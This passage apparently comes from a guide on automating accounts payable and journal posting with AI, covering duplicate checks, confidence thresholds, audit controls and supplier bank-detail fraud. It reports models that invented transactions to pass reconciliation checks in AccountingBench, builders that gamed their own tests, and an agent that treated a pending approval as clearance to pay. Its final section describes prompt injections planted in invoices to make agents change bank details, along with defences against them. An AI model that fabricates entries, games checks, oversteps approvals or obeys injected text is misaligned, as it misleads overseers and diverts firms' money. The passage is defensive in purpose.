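The firm could pay for this same order twice. Suppose the supplier hears about the short delivery and sends a corrected bill for $1,200, numbered 2207-A, while the original 2207 for $1,250 is still on hold. If a clerk approves the new bill and a colleague later releases the old one, the firm pays $2,450. A rule that looks for bills with the same number and date would miss the duplicate because the numbers differ.

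Fuzzy matching looks for near-matches across several details, such as the supplier, order number, amount, date and an invoice number stripped of punctuation. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a fuzzy-matching agent separately from the agents that validate invoices and execute payments. This separation is sensible because a second copy of an invoice may arrive after the first has passed every other check. A final search just before payment would catch it.

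When goods have a purchase order, matching invoices to the order also guards against duplicates, because the first invoice leaves no unbilled units. Rent, electricity and legal fees often have no order, so the duplicate check matters more for them. It also gives more false alarms, because two $900 rent bills a month apart are probably both valid. A model can read both bills and detect that they cover different months. The safest automatic action is to put the later invoice on hold, since a clerk can lift a hold in seconds.

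### What a confidence score is worth

Confidence scores are calibrated if items scored 95% are right 95% of the time. To check, a firm takes items for which an accountant has confirmed the correct answers, groups them by score and counts how many the system got right in each group. Of 400 codes scored at about 95%, around 380 should be right, though the count would usually fall anywhere between about 371 and 388 by chance. If only 352 are right, the system is overconfident, because its accuracy on those codes is 88%. The firm should test amounts, account codes and tax codes separately, because a system can be well calibrated on one and overconfident on another.

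Besides being calibrated, confidence scores have to separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that scored every code at 95% and got 95% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which codes to review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, using two models that read document images. The models' stated confidence was higher for a correct reading than for a wrong one only 55% to 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

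Asking the same model five times and counting how often its answers agreed was no better, because the models often repeated the same wrong value. Jin and colleagues then combined four checks that didn't rely on the model's own answer alone: whether the print was legible, whether the value was where that field usually appears, whether the amounts added up, and whether a second model read the same value. The combined score ranked correct readings above wrong ones at least 90% of the time.

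With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted fields, the system could accept between 0.1% and 7% of fields using the models' own confidence signals, and 49% to 72% using the combined score. But a 10% target is far too loose for payments. If each invoice has six fields, and each field has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about 53% of invoices will have every field right.

### Setting the threshold

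Raising the threshold sends more items to people and lets fewer errors through. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives two quantities to watch. Coverage is the share of items that score at or above the threshold, and selective risk is the average loss (here, the error rate) among those items. A vendor who advertises "99% accuracy on accepted invoices" without giving the coverage may be accepting only the easiest tenth of invoices.

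In this invented example, a firm codes 5,000 invoices a month. Reviewing an invoice costs 50 cents, an error that gets through costs $20, and the clerks catch every error in the invoices they review.

| Threshold | Accepted automatically | Error rate among accepted | Errors accepted | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | $2,400 | $500 | $2,900 |
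| 95% | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | $600 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| 99% | 1,500 | 0.4% | 6 | $120 | $1,750 | $1,870 |

The middle threshold is cheapest here. If each error cost $100, the totals would be $12,500, $4,000 and $2,350, and the firm should choose 99%. Because the best threshold depends on the cost of an error, a firm shouldn't use the same one for every field. It should also choose the threshold on one sample of invoices and test it once on another, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends, because the threshold that looks best on the first sample may do so partly by luck.

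### New layouts and COSO's controls on data capture

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail when a supplier redesigns its invoice. Suppose the new layout puts the account's total balance, including last month's unpaid bill, where the invoice total used to be. The model reads the balance clearly, records it as the invoice total and gives it a high confidence score. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) explains that a model's self-assessed confidence misses errors whose causes it can't observe, such as ambiguous layouts, illegible originals and scanning noise. The firm's earlier calibration test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because its sample contained no invoices with the new layout.

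A better system assigns lower confidence to pages with unfamiliar layouts. In the OCBC tests, the number of similar layouts the system had already processed influenced the combined score more than anything else. The drawback is a longer queue for the clerks whenever a large supplier changes its template.

Emett and colleagues' guidance for COSO lists several controls for this stage. Low-scoring fields go to a person, and two people review each new template before the system uses it on live documents. The firm tests changes alongside the existing version. It stores each field's score with the file, software version and capture method, so staff can trace a wrong number to its origin. It also tracks accuracy by document type and regularly rechecks extracted values against the source.

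Tracking accuracy by document type matters because an average can hide poor results on one type. In one of the guidance's examples, a tool for extracting contract clauses was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes. The procurement team whose software misread a new contract template as "no discount" later added an automatic flag for new templates and a quarterly review day.

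The guidance also warns of "threshold creep", in which the system gradually accepts more than it should. A manager might lower the threshold from 95% to 93% during one busy month-end and to 90% during the next, without anyone deciding to accept four times as many errors. Requiring more than one person to approve each change makes the decision visible.

### AppSci-Bench's invoice-screening task

Coding and matching deal with one invoice at a time, but a firm may also want a screener that looks across contracts and policies and flags whatever a person should examine. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Uniphore, includes such a screener among its seven tasks. Each model had to interview a simulated manager, who disclosed the firm's rules only when asked, and then build an agent to screen the invoices. The practice data contained no examples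 of several fault types, so a model that relied on the data alone could not learn about them.

The finished agents then reviewed 60 new invoices. Correctly deciding whether to flag an invoice counted for 30% of the score, the share of faulty invoices found for 30%, and naming the right type of fault for 20%. A second model awarded the remaining 20% for an explanation that an AP reviewer could act on. Each model built three agents, and the main score is the average across invoices of the worst of the three results on each invoice.

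| Model | Building software | Score without instructions to test and improve | Score with those instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | AppSci-Agent | 97.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 55.2% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AppSci-Agent | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 13.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | AppSci-Agent | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 81.4% | 16.3% |
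| Kimi K3 | AppSci-Agent | 19.0% | 15.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11% at best, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored zero. The instructions had no reliable effect across the benchmark, and the large swings in scores are weak evidence about them. Several swings came from individual screeners that returned answers in the wrong format, including two of Claude Opus 5's three screeners in the 26% result. In accounts payable, such a failure would probably be obvious on the first day, unlike a screener that runs smoothly and misses faults.

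Two people who built screeners with help from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99% each and rated the task's difficulty at 2 out of 5. The model averaged 72% working alone. The two people had drawn out 92% of the manager's requirements, which suggests knowing what to ask matters more here than skill at reading invoices.

The builders' own tests were poor predictors of performance on the invoices. In the one improvement step that Srivastava and colleagues analysed on this task, Claude Opus 4.8's score on its own test rose by 54.9 points, while its score on the 60 invoices didn't change. In separate trials across the benchmark, the simulated manager suggested skipping validation, and the builders complied in all six cases the researchers could score. A buyer should therefore test a screener on faults that its builder has never seen.

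### A flag that adds a check and a flag that replaces one

Srivastava and colleagues also listed safeguards for the screener, including read-only access and a person who makes the final decision on each flag. These safeguards don't settle whether a clerk still checks the invoices without a flag. If a clerk does, the flag is an extra control, but if nobody opens those invoices, the flag has replaced the clerk's check and every fault the model misses goes through.

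In a hypothetical month, 40 invoices contain errors. A clerk catches 70% of them working alone and 95% when a flag shows where to look.

| Arrangement | Errors caught if the model flags 80% | Errors caught if the model flags 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 28 | 28 |
| Flag added, clerk checks the rest as carefully as before | 36 | 34 |
| Flag added, clerk catches only 20% of unflagged errors | 32 | 26 |
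| Flag replaces the check, clerk opens only flagged invoices | 30 | 23 |

Replacing the clerk's check with the model can help only if the model is good enough, and the firm has to know that beforehand. Adding a flag to the clerk's check can work with a weaker model, provided the clerk keeps checking as carefully as before. In the third row, a weak model and an inattentive clerk together do worse than the clerk did alone.

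Some evidence supports replacing the clerks' full check with the flag. In *Better Bill GPT*, the best model made the right approval decision on 92% of legal invoices, while experienced lawyers managed at most 72%. But Onit, the vendor that ran the study, has an interest in the result, and legal invoices differ from invoices for goods. An AP team could run the flag beside the full check for a few months and count the errors that only the clerks found, since those would get through if the flag replaced the full check.

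### When to accept codes and matches automatically

A firm can reasonably accept the code for a low-value bill without review if the supplier is familiar, its past bills nearly all went to the same account, and the layout isn't new. Some accounts should always go to a person, whatever the amount, including fixed assets and client entertainment. So should a director's private shopping, because even a supermarket bill for less than $5 can cause trouble with the tax authorities. The firm also needs a monthly limit on the total value it accepts without review, because 1,000 bills at $40 each add up to $40,000.

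An accountant should then check a random sample of the accepted codes. If all 300 codes in a sample are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but an error-free sample of 100 shows only that it is probably below 3%. The entry remains a draft after its code is accepted, and letting it post automatically is a separate decision with its own risks.

A match needs more care because in some firms it is the last decision about an individual invoice. The budget holder approved the purchase order weeks earlier, so a matched invoice goes straight into the payment batch, and the person who releases the batch sees a list of suppliers and a total. Whoever accepts the match there has in effect authorised the payment. A firm can check whether it works this way by asking whether a matched invoice would be paid if nobody touched it again.

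*TRACE* (2026) gives a worked example of an agent that treats a match as clearance to pay. The agent handles a $45,000 invoice from a consultancy. Company policy requires procurement to review anything above $25,000, but the agent's written procedure is out of date. The database shows that this supplier needs procurement review and that procurement hasn't yet approved the order. The agent notes that the order is for the same amount and has the status "approved", and concludes that the three-way match is satisfied. At that step, the agent doesn't mention any record that the consultancy did the work, so it compared only two of the three documents.

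A fixed rule that blocks the "matched" status while an approval is pending or a receipt is missing could have stopped this invoice. Where a match leads straight to payment, only such rules should complete it without a person. A model may still propose that four cases contain 100 bolts, but the buyer has to confirm this, because a wrong case size would change how much the firm pays.

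## Posting journals without a person

After a clerk or a rule accepts a code, the entry is still a draft that anyone with access can change. Once it is posted to the general ledger, people and programs use it immediately. A posted expense raises what the firm owes and lowers its reported profit for the month, and its tax code affects the next tax return.

### What depends on a posted entry

Suppose an AI system posts the $3,500 equipment bill to Repairs. The repairs budget now looks spent, so a manager postpones work on a leaking roof. The mistake also affects later entries. Accountants depreciate equipment, which means they spread its cost over its useful life. Over five years, $3,500 comes to about $58 a month. But the ledger shows no equipment to depreciate, so the firm will miss all 60 monthly entries.

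An accountant who finds the mistake six months later can post a reversing entry, which repeats the original with the debits and credits swapped. She then records the bill correctly and adds about $350 of missed depreciation. This corrects the balances, but the roof has leaked for six months and the managers' old reports still show the wrong figures. If the bill also had the wrong tax code, the firm may need to correct a return it has already filed.

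If an accountant reverses an incorrect January entry before January closes, the month's accounts will be correct. After the close, she can either post the correction in February, which leaves January wrong and distorts February in the opposite direction, or have January reopened and its reports reissued. An AI agent's login should not be able to reopen a period or post to a closed one.

Even in an open period, staff have less time to catch a wrong entry if the system posts it late in the month. They have almost four weeks before the close to notice an error posted on the 3rd, but may have only a few hours for one posted on the last evening. A firm could switch off automatic posting for the last day or two, though a busy team will want it most then.

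The kind of entry also matters. Routine entries follow from a document or a schedule, such as a supplier's bill or the monthly rent. Estimates have no document that settles the amount, so an accountant has to judge, for example, how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. Manual adjustments are entries someone makes outside the usual process, often to correct an earlier one.

Software vendors don't always separate these kinds. A catalogue of 200 business agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* includes a single agent for "recurring entries, accruals, and adjustments". The promised benefit is "70% faster zero-touch journal entry processing", and the description gives no error rate.

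### The accrual that nobody posted

An accrual records an expense in the month the firm receives a service, even if the bill comes later. In the COSO case described earlier, an AI process stopped making accruals for a supplier that had switched from monthly to quarterly billing. Suppose a cleaning company charges $10,000 a month and used to bill at each month-end. For January to March, it instead sends one $30,000 bill on 31 March.

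At the end of January, the firm should debit Cleaning and credit Accrued Liabilities by $10,000. The AI process relies on the old billing pattern and posts nothing in January or February.

| | January | February | March | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expense | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Recorded expense | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Error in profit | +$10,000 | +$10,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
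| Error in liabilities at period-end | −$10,000 | −$20,000 | $0 | $0 |

By the end of February the firm owes $20,000 more than its ledger shows, and the whole $30,000 is then charged to March. The quarterly total is correct, so someone who reads only the quarterly accounts would not notice the error.

The accountants in the COSO case found the gap at month-end, but a variance analysis that looks only at totals can easily miss an error like this. If the firm spends $400,000 a month on services and investigates differences above 5%, a missing $10,000 is 2.5% of the total and would not be investigated. An analysis by supplier would show the same error as a 100% fall.

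A confidence threshold would not have caught the missing entry, because it applies only to entries that the system proposes. Emett and colleagues describe three other remedies. The team added alerts for changes in billing patterns, and the controller, who is responsible for the firm's accounting, began to review the accrual logic at every close. A person now immediately investigates any variance above a set size.

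Keeping a person's approval at level 2 might not have helped either. Workday's *How AI in Accounting Helps Close Your Books* describes AI that drafts monthly accruals from past periods for staff to review and approve. An approver who looks only at the drafts won't notice a missing accrual. The approver also needs a list of expected expenses, so that a fixed rule can flag any supplier on it with neither a bill nor an accrual at month-end.

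Correcting the omission can lead to double counting. If someone adds the two missing accruals and the system then posts the whole March bill to Cleaning, the quarter's expense is $50,000 instead of $30,000. The March entry should debit Accrued Liabilities for $20,000 and Cleaning for $10,000.

### Errors that build up over a year

In the summer of 2025, the AI research team Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, which tested how models' errors develop over a year of monthly closes. The models worked from the financial data of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's figures, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). Later in the year,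 the balances differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that other models couldn't close even one month.

Part of the problem was that the models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data. They then struggled to correct the entries and eventually stopped trying. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so uncorrected errors carried forward. The models also had trouble with accruals, depreciation and deferred revenue, which is money received for services the firm has yet to deliver. Lee says they tended to revert to cash-basis accounting, which records a transaction only when money moves. Under that method, the cleaning company's $10,000 would be missing at the end of both January and February.

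The models had nonetheless passed reconciliation checks along the way. Readers on frontpage, a news forum, quote Penrose's explanation that models could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. Human bookkeepers sometimes do something similar with a "plug", an entry made only so that two totals agree.

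A bank reconciliation is therefore a poor check on an agent that can create the entries needed to make it balance. The software could refuse any entry without a supporting document and stop the agent from using the same document twice. That would block invented transactions but might let through a real document unrelated to the entry, so a person still has to check a sample of entries against their documents.

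The models tested in AccountingBench are now more than a year old. Newer ones would probably do better, but it is less clear whether their errors would still build up from month to month. APEX-Accounting tested newer models, but it covers each company at only one month-end, so it can't show whether an error in January would affect February.

### Conditions for automatic posting

COSO's guidance gives an example of an agent that posts reconciliation entries at level 3. The agent posts an entry only if the match scores above a validated threshold and breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person, with enough context for them to decide. The table combines this example with the guidance's other controls on posting.

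| Condition | In practice | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Validated threshold | The firm has checked how often entries above the score are right | Wrong entries with high scores |
| No policy exception | Fixed rules stop entries that need a person, such as any from a new supplier | A plausible entry that the system has no authority to post |
| Locked settings | More than one person approves each change, and staff sample the entries that follow | A manager loosening the rules to clear a queue |
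| Separate configurer and reviewer | Whoever sets the rules does not check the results | Someone changing a rule to hide an entry |
| Full log | The system stores the source, score and model version, and staff record why they overrode it | A fault whose other victims nobody can trace |
| Manual re-performance | An accountant periodically repeats the reconciliation by hand | A slow decline in accuracy |

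Fixed rules on accounts deserve particular attention, because a wrong account is harder to detect than unequal debits and credits. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tests models on accounting for crypto-assets, found at least one wrongly used account in 2,328 of 4,248 runs and a wrong amount in only 198. In 2,141 of those 2,328 runs, the model's answer had as many lines as the correct one, so the model had usually substituted one account for another. Crypto-assets are an unusual area of accounting, and a model would probably make fewer such mistakes with routine bills, such as those for stationery.

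A firm can reduce these errors by listing the accounts that each kind of entry may use. Public Accountant reports that Digits, an accounting-software company, reduced miscoding by blocking suggestions outside the client's chart of accounts. A tighter rule could limit phone bills to Telephone and the related tax and supplier accounts. It would not help with the $3,500 machine part, which could plausibly go to either Repairs or Equipment.

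The agent's explanation also doesn't reliably match its entry. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* warns that a model may identify a discrepancy early, then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it. Reviewers should compare the posted lines with the source documents, even if the explanation is correct.

A wrong setting can affect many entries at once. In another of COSO's examples, a service centre used AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. A faulty currency setting turned several matches into exceptions and delayed the close by two days. The centre then added an automatic morning check of exchange rates and a dashboard for the controller. This fault was easy to notice because it stopped entries from going through, but a setting that wrongly let matches through could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

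### How automatic posting expands

Threshold creep is easiest to see when a manager lowers the threshold at a busy month-end, but more entries can also start to post automatically when the threshold stays the same. Suppose 3,000 of a firm's 5,000 monthly entries score above the 95% threshold. The vendor then updates its model to a version that gives higher scores, and 4,000 entries pass. Nobody asked to change the threshold, so the rule requiring several approvals to change it never applied.

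Learning from past postings can have a similar effect if the system treats every unreversed entry as correct. After a few months, the score may mainly reflect how often the system has made the same posting before.

The firm should therefore track the number and total value of the entries that post automatically, and treat any unexplained jump as a change that needs approval. Emett and colleagues also recommend watching for shifts in the spread of confidence scores and tracking how often staff reverse or override entries. But a falling reversal rate may mean either that the system has improved or that fewer people are checking the entries.

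Manual re-performance can show which explanation is right. The accountant should start from the bills, contracts and bank statements, because someone who starts from the ledger can check only the entries that were posted. The cleaning company's missing accruals would not be in a sample of posted entries, however large.

### What US rules require of management and auditors

Management of a US public company must assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting, meaning the controls that make its accounts reliable, was effective at year-end. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposes this duty, according to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for these companies' auditors. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on those controls. Private companies don't have these duties, although their lenders and owners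 may ask similar questions.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which governs the auditor's work, does not allow a company's controls to be called effective if they have even one material weakness. A material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that an error large enough to matter to investors would get through. It can exist even when the accounts contain no such error, so showing that a posting agent's entries were right all year is not enough to defend its use. The company also has to show that its controls would have prevented or caught a serious mistake in time.

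The standard requires auditors to evaluate how the company initiates, authorises, records and processes journal entries at the end of a period. They also assess how much the process depends on information technology, who in management takes part, and what types of adjusting entries it produces. If an AI agent posts the entries, auditors would want to know who can change its instructions and what happens to the entries it does not post.

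Auditors can use tests done by the company's own staff, but the PCAOB tells them not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent. An internal auditor's re-performance is therefore likely to be more useful than tests by the team that configured the agent. The assessment describes the controls at year-end, so a company that switches on automatic posting in November will have only a few weeks of evidence by the end of December.

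Auditors also examine journal entries for signs of fraud, and PCAOB staff say they still find many deficiencies in this work. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), which gives the staff's views and is not a rule, lists features that fraudulent entries often have. These entries may involve rarely used accounts, contain round numbers, come from people who don't normally make entries, or appear at the end of a period with little or no explanation.

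An agent makes two of these signs less useful, because all its entries come from the same user account and it can write a convincing explanation for every one. The staff also warn that managers can override controls through automated entries as well as manual ones. For example, a manager could instruct the agent to treat one supplier's bills as payments for next year's services. That would raise this year's profit through entries that look routine, so the log needs to record who changed the instruction and when.

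The log also has to be complete. PCAOB staff say auditors should test whether the company's list of journal entries is complete before choosing entries to examine. They also describe audit firms that use technology specialists to identify which entries are manual and which are automated. A company can make automated entries easier to identify by marking every entry its agent posted without review. For uses of AI with a significant impact, COSO suggests keeping the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, settings and plug-ins.

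When an AI system makes a mistake, KPMG advises companies to consider whether the mistake reveals a control deficiency. For example, a team that rewrites the agent's prompt after a missed accrual should also ask why no control caught the omission earlier and whether other suppliers' accruals are missing.

Emett and colleagues expect companies to judge AI increasingly by acceptable ranges on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, rather than by a single pass or fail. These ranges are useful for running the system, but an acceptable average can hide a material weakness. Suppose an agent posts 4,000 entries a month worth $900 each and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If the errors are scattered, they affect about $18,000 a month. But if the agent also records a $1.5 million annual software contract as an asset instead of an expense, that one entry could misstate the year's profit by $1.5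 million and barely change the error rate.

### Ranking the entries

The table runs from the entries a firm can most safely post automatically to those it should leave to an accountant.

| Type of entry | Example | Highest sensible level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recurring entry | Monthly rent of $2,000 | 3, using a fixed rule | A contract or schedule gives the amount and account |
| Low-value bill with a familiar code | $40 of stationery | 3 | The error is small and the bill remains as evidence |
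| Accrual of a varying amount | Electricity used but not yet billed | 2 | The past pattern may no longer apply |
| Transfer between accounts | Moving a bill from Repairs to Equipment | 2 | Someone has to decide which account is right |
| Entry between companies in a group | A charge for shared office space | 2 | An error can affect two sets of books |
| Unusual manual adjustment | Writing off a disputed balance | 2, with a second reviewer | It may bypass the usual controls and could hide fraud |
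| Entry after the close | A late correction to January | 1 | Reports may already have gone out |
| Year-end estimate | Customers' debts that the firm won't recover | 1 | No document settles the amount |

The first type doesn't need a language model. The cleaning company's accrual would also have been of this type if the firm had based it on the contract, because the price stayed at $10,000 a month even though the billing dates changed. A fixed rule would then have posted the correct amount in January and February.

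For low-value bills, the limit should apply to the supplier's monthly total as well as to each entry. Otherwise a supplier could stay below a $250 limit by splitting a $6,000 job into 30 bills of $200.

Entries between group companies rank lower partly because PCAOB staff list intercompany transactions among the features of accounts that may contain inappropriate entries. These entries may also be difficult for models. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, they made up 454 of the 1,073 cases in which a model applied the wrong accounting treatment.

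A model can still help with year-end estimates by collecting overdue invoices, customers' payment records and any emails about disputes. The accountant should choose the amount before seeing the model's suggestion, then record the reasons and any evidence for a different figure.

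## Adding suppliers and changing their bank details

An accountant can reverse a wrong journal entry, even a large one, before any money moves. Replacing a bank account number in the supplier master file changes no balance in the ledger, but every later payment to that supplier then goes to the new account.

Suppose a firm pays a parts supplier about $20,000 every two weeks. On 1 March, a criminal persuades the firm to change the supplier's bank details to those of an account he controls. The firm sends three payments to that account before the supplier's bookkeeper calls on 8 April to ask about the unpaid bills. The firm has lost about $60,000 and will usually still owe the supplier the same amount.

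Each payment passed its ordinary checks. The supplier had delivered the parts, so the three-way match succeeded and the budget holder approved a real bill. The payments were their usual size, so no limit stopped them. The bank reconciliation agreed because the amount that left the bank was the amount in the ledger. These checks establish whether the firm owes the money, but they rely on the supplier file for the bank details, and those were wrong.

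Adding a supplier carries a similar risk. An invented supplier has no purchase orders, so its invoices for goods should fail the match, but many firms buy repairs or consultancy without an order, and invoices for those skip this check. A duplicate record for a real supplier, with a slightly different name and another bank account, is harder to notice, and controls that cover only changes to existing records will miss it.

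### How common the fraud is

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account, usually to divert a payment. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints rose 16% from 2024, and reported losses rose 10%. The average loss was about $123,000, though a few very large cases may account for much of it. The category also includes fraud outside accounts payable. One of the FBI's examples is a Missouri home buyer who received false instructions for a payment of more than $1.3 million.

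Only 135 of these complaints mentioned AI, and they account for about 1% of the losses. The true share is probably higher, since victims can't always tell whether software wrote an email or imitated a voice.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for treasury and finance staff, surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026. AFP (2026) reports that 76% of organisations experienced actual or attempted payments fraud in 2025, and that email compromise affected 74%, up from 63% a year earlier according to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026). But the caption on AFP's chart describes the 74% as a share of the organisations that experienced payments fraud. If the caption is right, the share of all respondents is about 56%. The fraud and email compromise figures both include failed attempts, so they don't measure how likely a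 firm is to lose money.

Posing as a supplier is one of the commonest methods. In its previous survey, AFP found that 60% of respondents had encountered it.

### A fraudulent request to a clerk

In this invented example, the firm owes Marlow Machines $48,000, due on the 28th. A criminal has obtained the password of Marlow's bookkeeper and has been reading her email, so he knows the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the name of the clerk who handles the account.

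On the 18th, he replies to an email thread from the bookkeeper's real address. He says that Marlow has changed banks and attaches a letter on Marlow's letterhead. The clerk finds that the email address matches the one on file and that the invoice number is correct. To be careful, she calls the phone number under the bookkeeper's signature, and the criminal's accomplice confirms the new account.

She edits the supplier file. The software sends a notice to Marlow's email address, and the criminal deletes it. On the 28th, a supervisor sees the expected $48,000 for Marlow Machines in the payment batch and releases it. Marlow calls about the unpaid bill two weeks later.

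The clerk made three checks, but the criminal controlled the evidence for all of them. One respondent to AFP's survey described a similar mistake, in which staff confirmed new bank details by calling the number in a fraudster's email. The firm avoided a loss only by luck. Its system failed to save the change correctly, so the first payment went to the real account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the firm sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires.

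Another respondent described a criminal who took over a key supplier's mailbox, sent forged invoices and requested a change of bank account. While the invoices went through every normal approval step, staff entered the new account before the treasury department could confirm it.

A convincing voice or face is no better evidence if the criminal arranged the call. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email supposedly from the chief financial officer. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a realistic AI imitation, which the criminals had made from public footage. The employee sent about $25.6 million to five accounts in 15 transfers, according to SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to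 scammers*. He discovered the fraud a week after the first email, when he contacted head office directly. He hadn't changed a supplier's record, but he made the clerk's mistake of checking a suspicious message through a channel that its sender had supplied.

### The same request to an AI system

If an AI agent reads the inbox and can edit the supplier file, the criminal can send it the same email. The agent finds that the address and invoice number match the firm's records, reads the letter and changes the account within seconds, perhaps at two in the morning. A clerk might have known that Marlow's bookkeeper was on holiday, or wondered why a local company had moved its account abroad.

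The agent can compare a sender's address with the one on file letter by letter every time, while a busy clerk may miss a single changed letter. This check doesn't help when a fraudster writes from the supplier's own mailbox.

The criminal can also try prompt injection, which means writing text meant for the model instead of the clerk. A model receives both the firm's instructions and the supplier's document as text, so it may follow instructions in the document as if they came from the firm. Any outside material could carry an injection, including an invoice, an attachment or a forwarded email.

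Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* describes a hypothetical agent with permission to edit bank details. The agent mistakes text in an invoice's notes for an instruction to change the supplier's account and rush the payment. Eftsure sells payment verification, so it has an interest in describing this danger, but the scenario requires only access that some firms already give their agents.

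A firm needs different defences against prompt injections and lies sent from a hijacked mailbox. A better model might detect more injections, but it can't detect a lie if everything in the message is consistent with the firm's records, so someone has to obtain evidence from outside the message.

### How agents performed in tests

*Render Before Reading* (September 2026) examines a defence that turns outside text into a picture before the model reads it. People tried to write documents that would make an agent pursue an attacker's goal. In one of the tests where the agent had to pay a bill, a plausible-looking invoice succeeded against all four models when they read it as text, and against three of the four when they read it as a picture.

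The invoice also misled Claude Opus 4.7 in some tests, although more elaborate attempts that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT often failed against Opus. The researchers caution that this difference doesn't explain in general why a model is susceptible. People found these attacks by trying many approaches, so the results don't show how often a typical attempt succeeds. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which may be more resistant.

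*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) gives rates from a much larger number of trials. Models produced industrial documents, such as customs classifications and inspection records, from source documents that contained an injection. The injection succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). On procurement tasks the rate was 62.8%, and attempts to falsify the output of those tasks succeeded 74% of the time. These figures average several models and several ways of inserting the text, so one product could do much better or worse, and the trials tested writing documents rather than paying bills.

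Even a far lower rate would be too high for an agent that can edit bank details. If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, a criminal who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some products screen incoming text for instructions before it reaches the agent. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one such filter let through a forged bill because the bill contained no explicit instruction, and the agent paid it.

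An agent's ordinary work may look correct even when an attack succeeds. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) therefore scores the attack separately from the user's task, by examining the agent's actions and the emails it sent. A firm that tests its own agent should compare the supplier file before and after each test. A test that checks only whether the agent paid the right invoice will record a success even if the agent also changed a bank account.

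### Separating reading from editing

The firm can prevent a prompt injection from directly changing the supplier file by splitting the work between two components. The first reads emails and attachments, but its login can't edit the file. It fills in a change request with the supplier number, the new account number and a link to the source document. The second, a fixed-rule program, checks the format and puts the request in a queue, where a person makes the change or rejects it. An injection that takes control of the first component can add a false request to the queue, but it can't change where the money goes unless the person accepts the request.

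This design doesn't show whether a request is genuine. The model reading a criminal's letter would accurately copy the account number, and a clerk who approved the request without reading it would put the criminal's change through. The form should also have no free-text notes for another model to read, since a prompt injection could pass through them from the first model to the second.

The separation works only if the agent has no other route to the file. Common routes include a bulk import, a website where suppliers log in to edit their own details, and an administrator's account that the agent shares. Eftsure recommends giving each agent its own identity and minimal access. It also recommends recording each agent's activity in the systems the agent uses, because the agent's own log may be incomplete.

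The payment software should take account numbers only from the supplier file. If it also accepts account numbers printed on invoices, a forged invoice can divert money without any change to the file. When the number on an invoice differs from the one in the file, the software should put the invoice on hold.

### Calling a number already on file

A call-back would have stopped the Marlow fraud if the clerk had used the phone number in the supplier file or the original contract. On a call-back, the clerk should ask the supplier to read out its new account number, because a busy person may say yes to "Does it end in 9028?"

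In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations said they verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Of these, 63% rated these calls very effective, the highest share for any of the eight measures against email fraud. The ratings are opinions, and AFP did not measure how many frauds the calls stopped.

Few firms can justify skipping the call to save time. Suppose a firm receives 30 bank-change requests a month and each call takes 10 minutes. At $30 an hour, the calls cost $1,800 a year. At the FBI's average loss of $123,000 per successful fraud, the calls break even if they prevent one fraud every 68 years.

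The number on file may also be wrong, because a criminal can ask the firm to update the supplier's phone number and then request the bank change a month later. Changes to contact details therefore need the same check, and the firm should keep the old number for the call. A new supplier has no number on file, so someone should find one independently, for instance from the buyer who negotiated the contract or the supplier's official registration.

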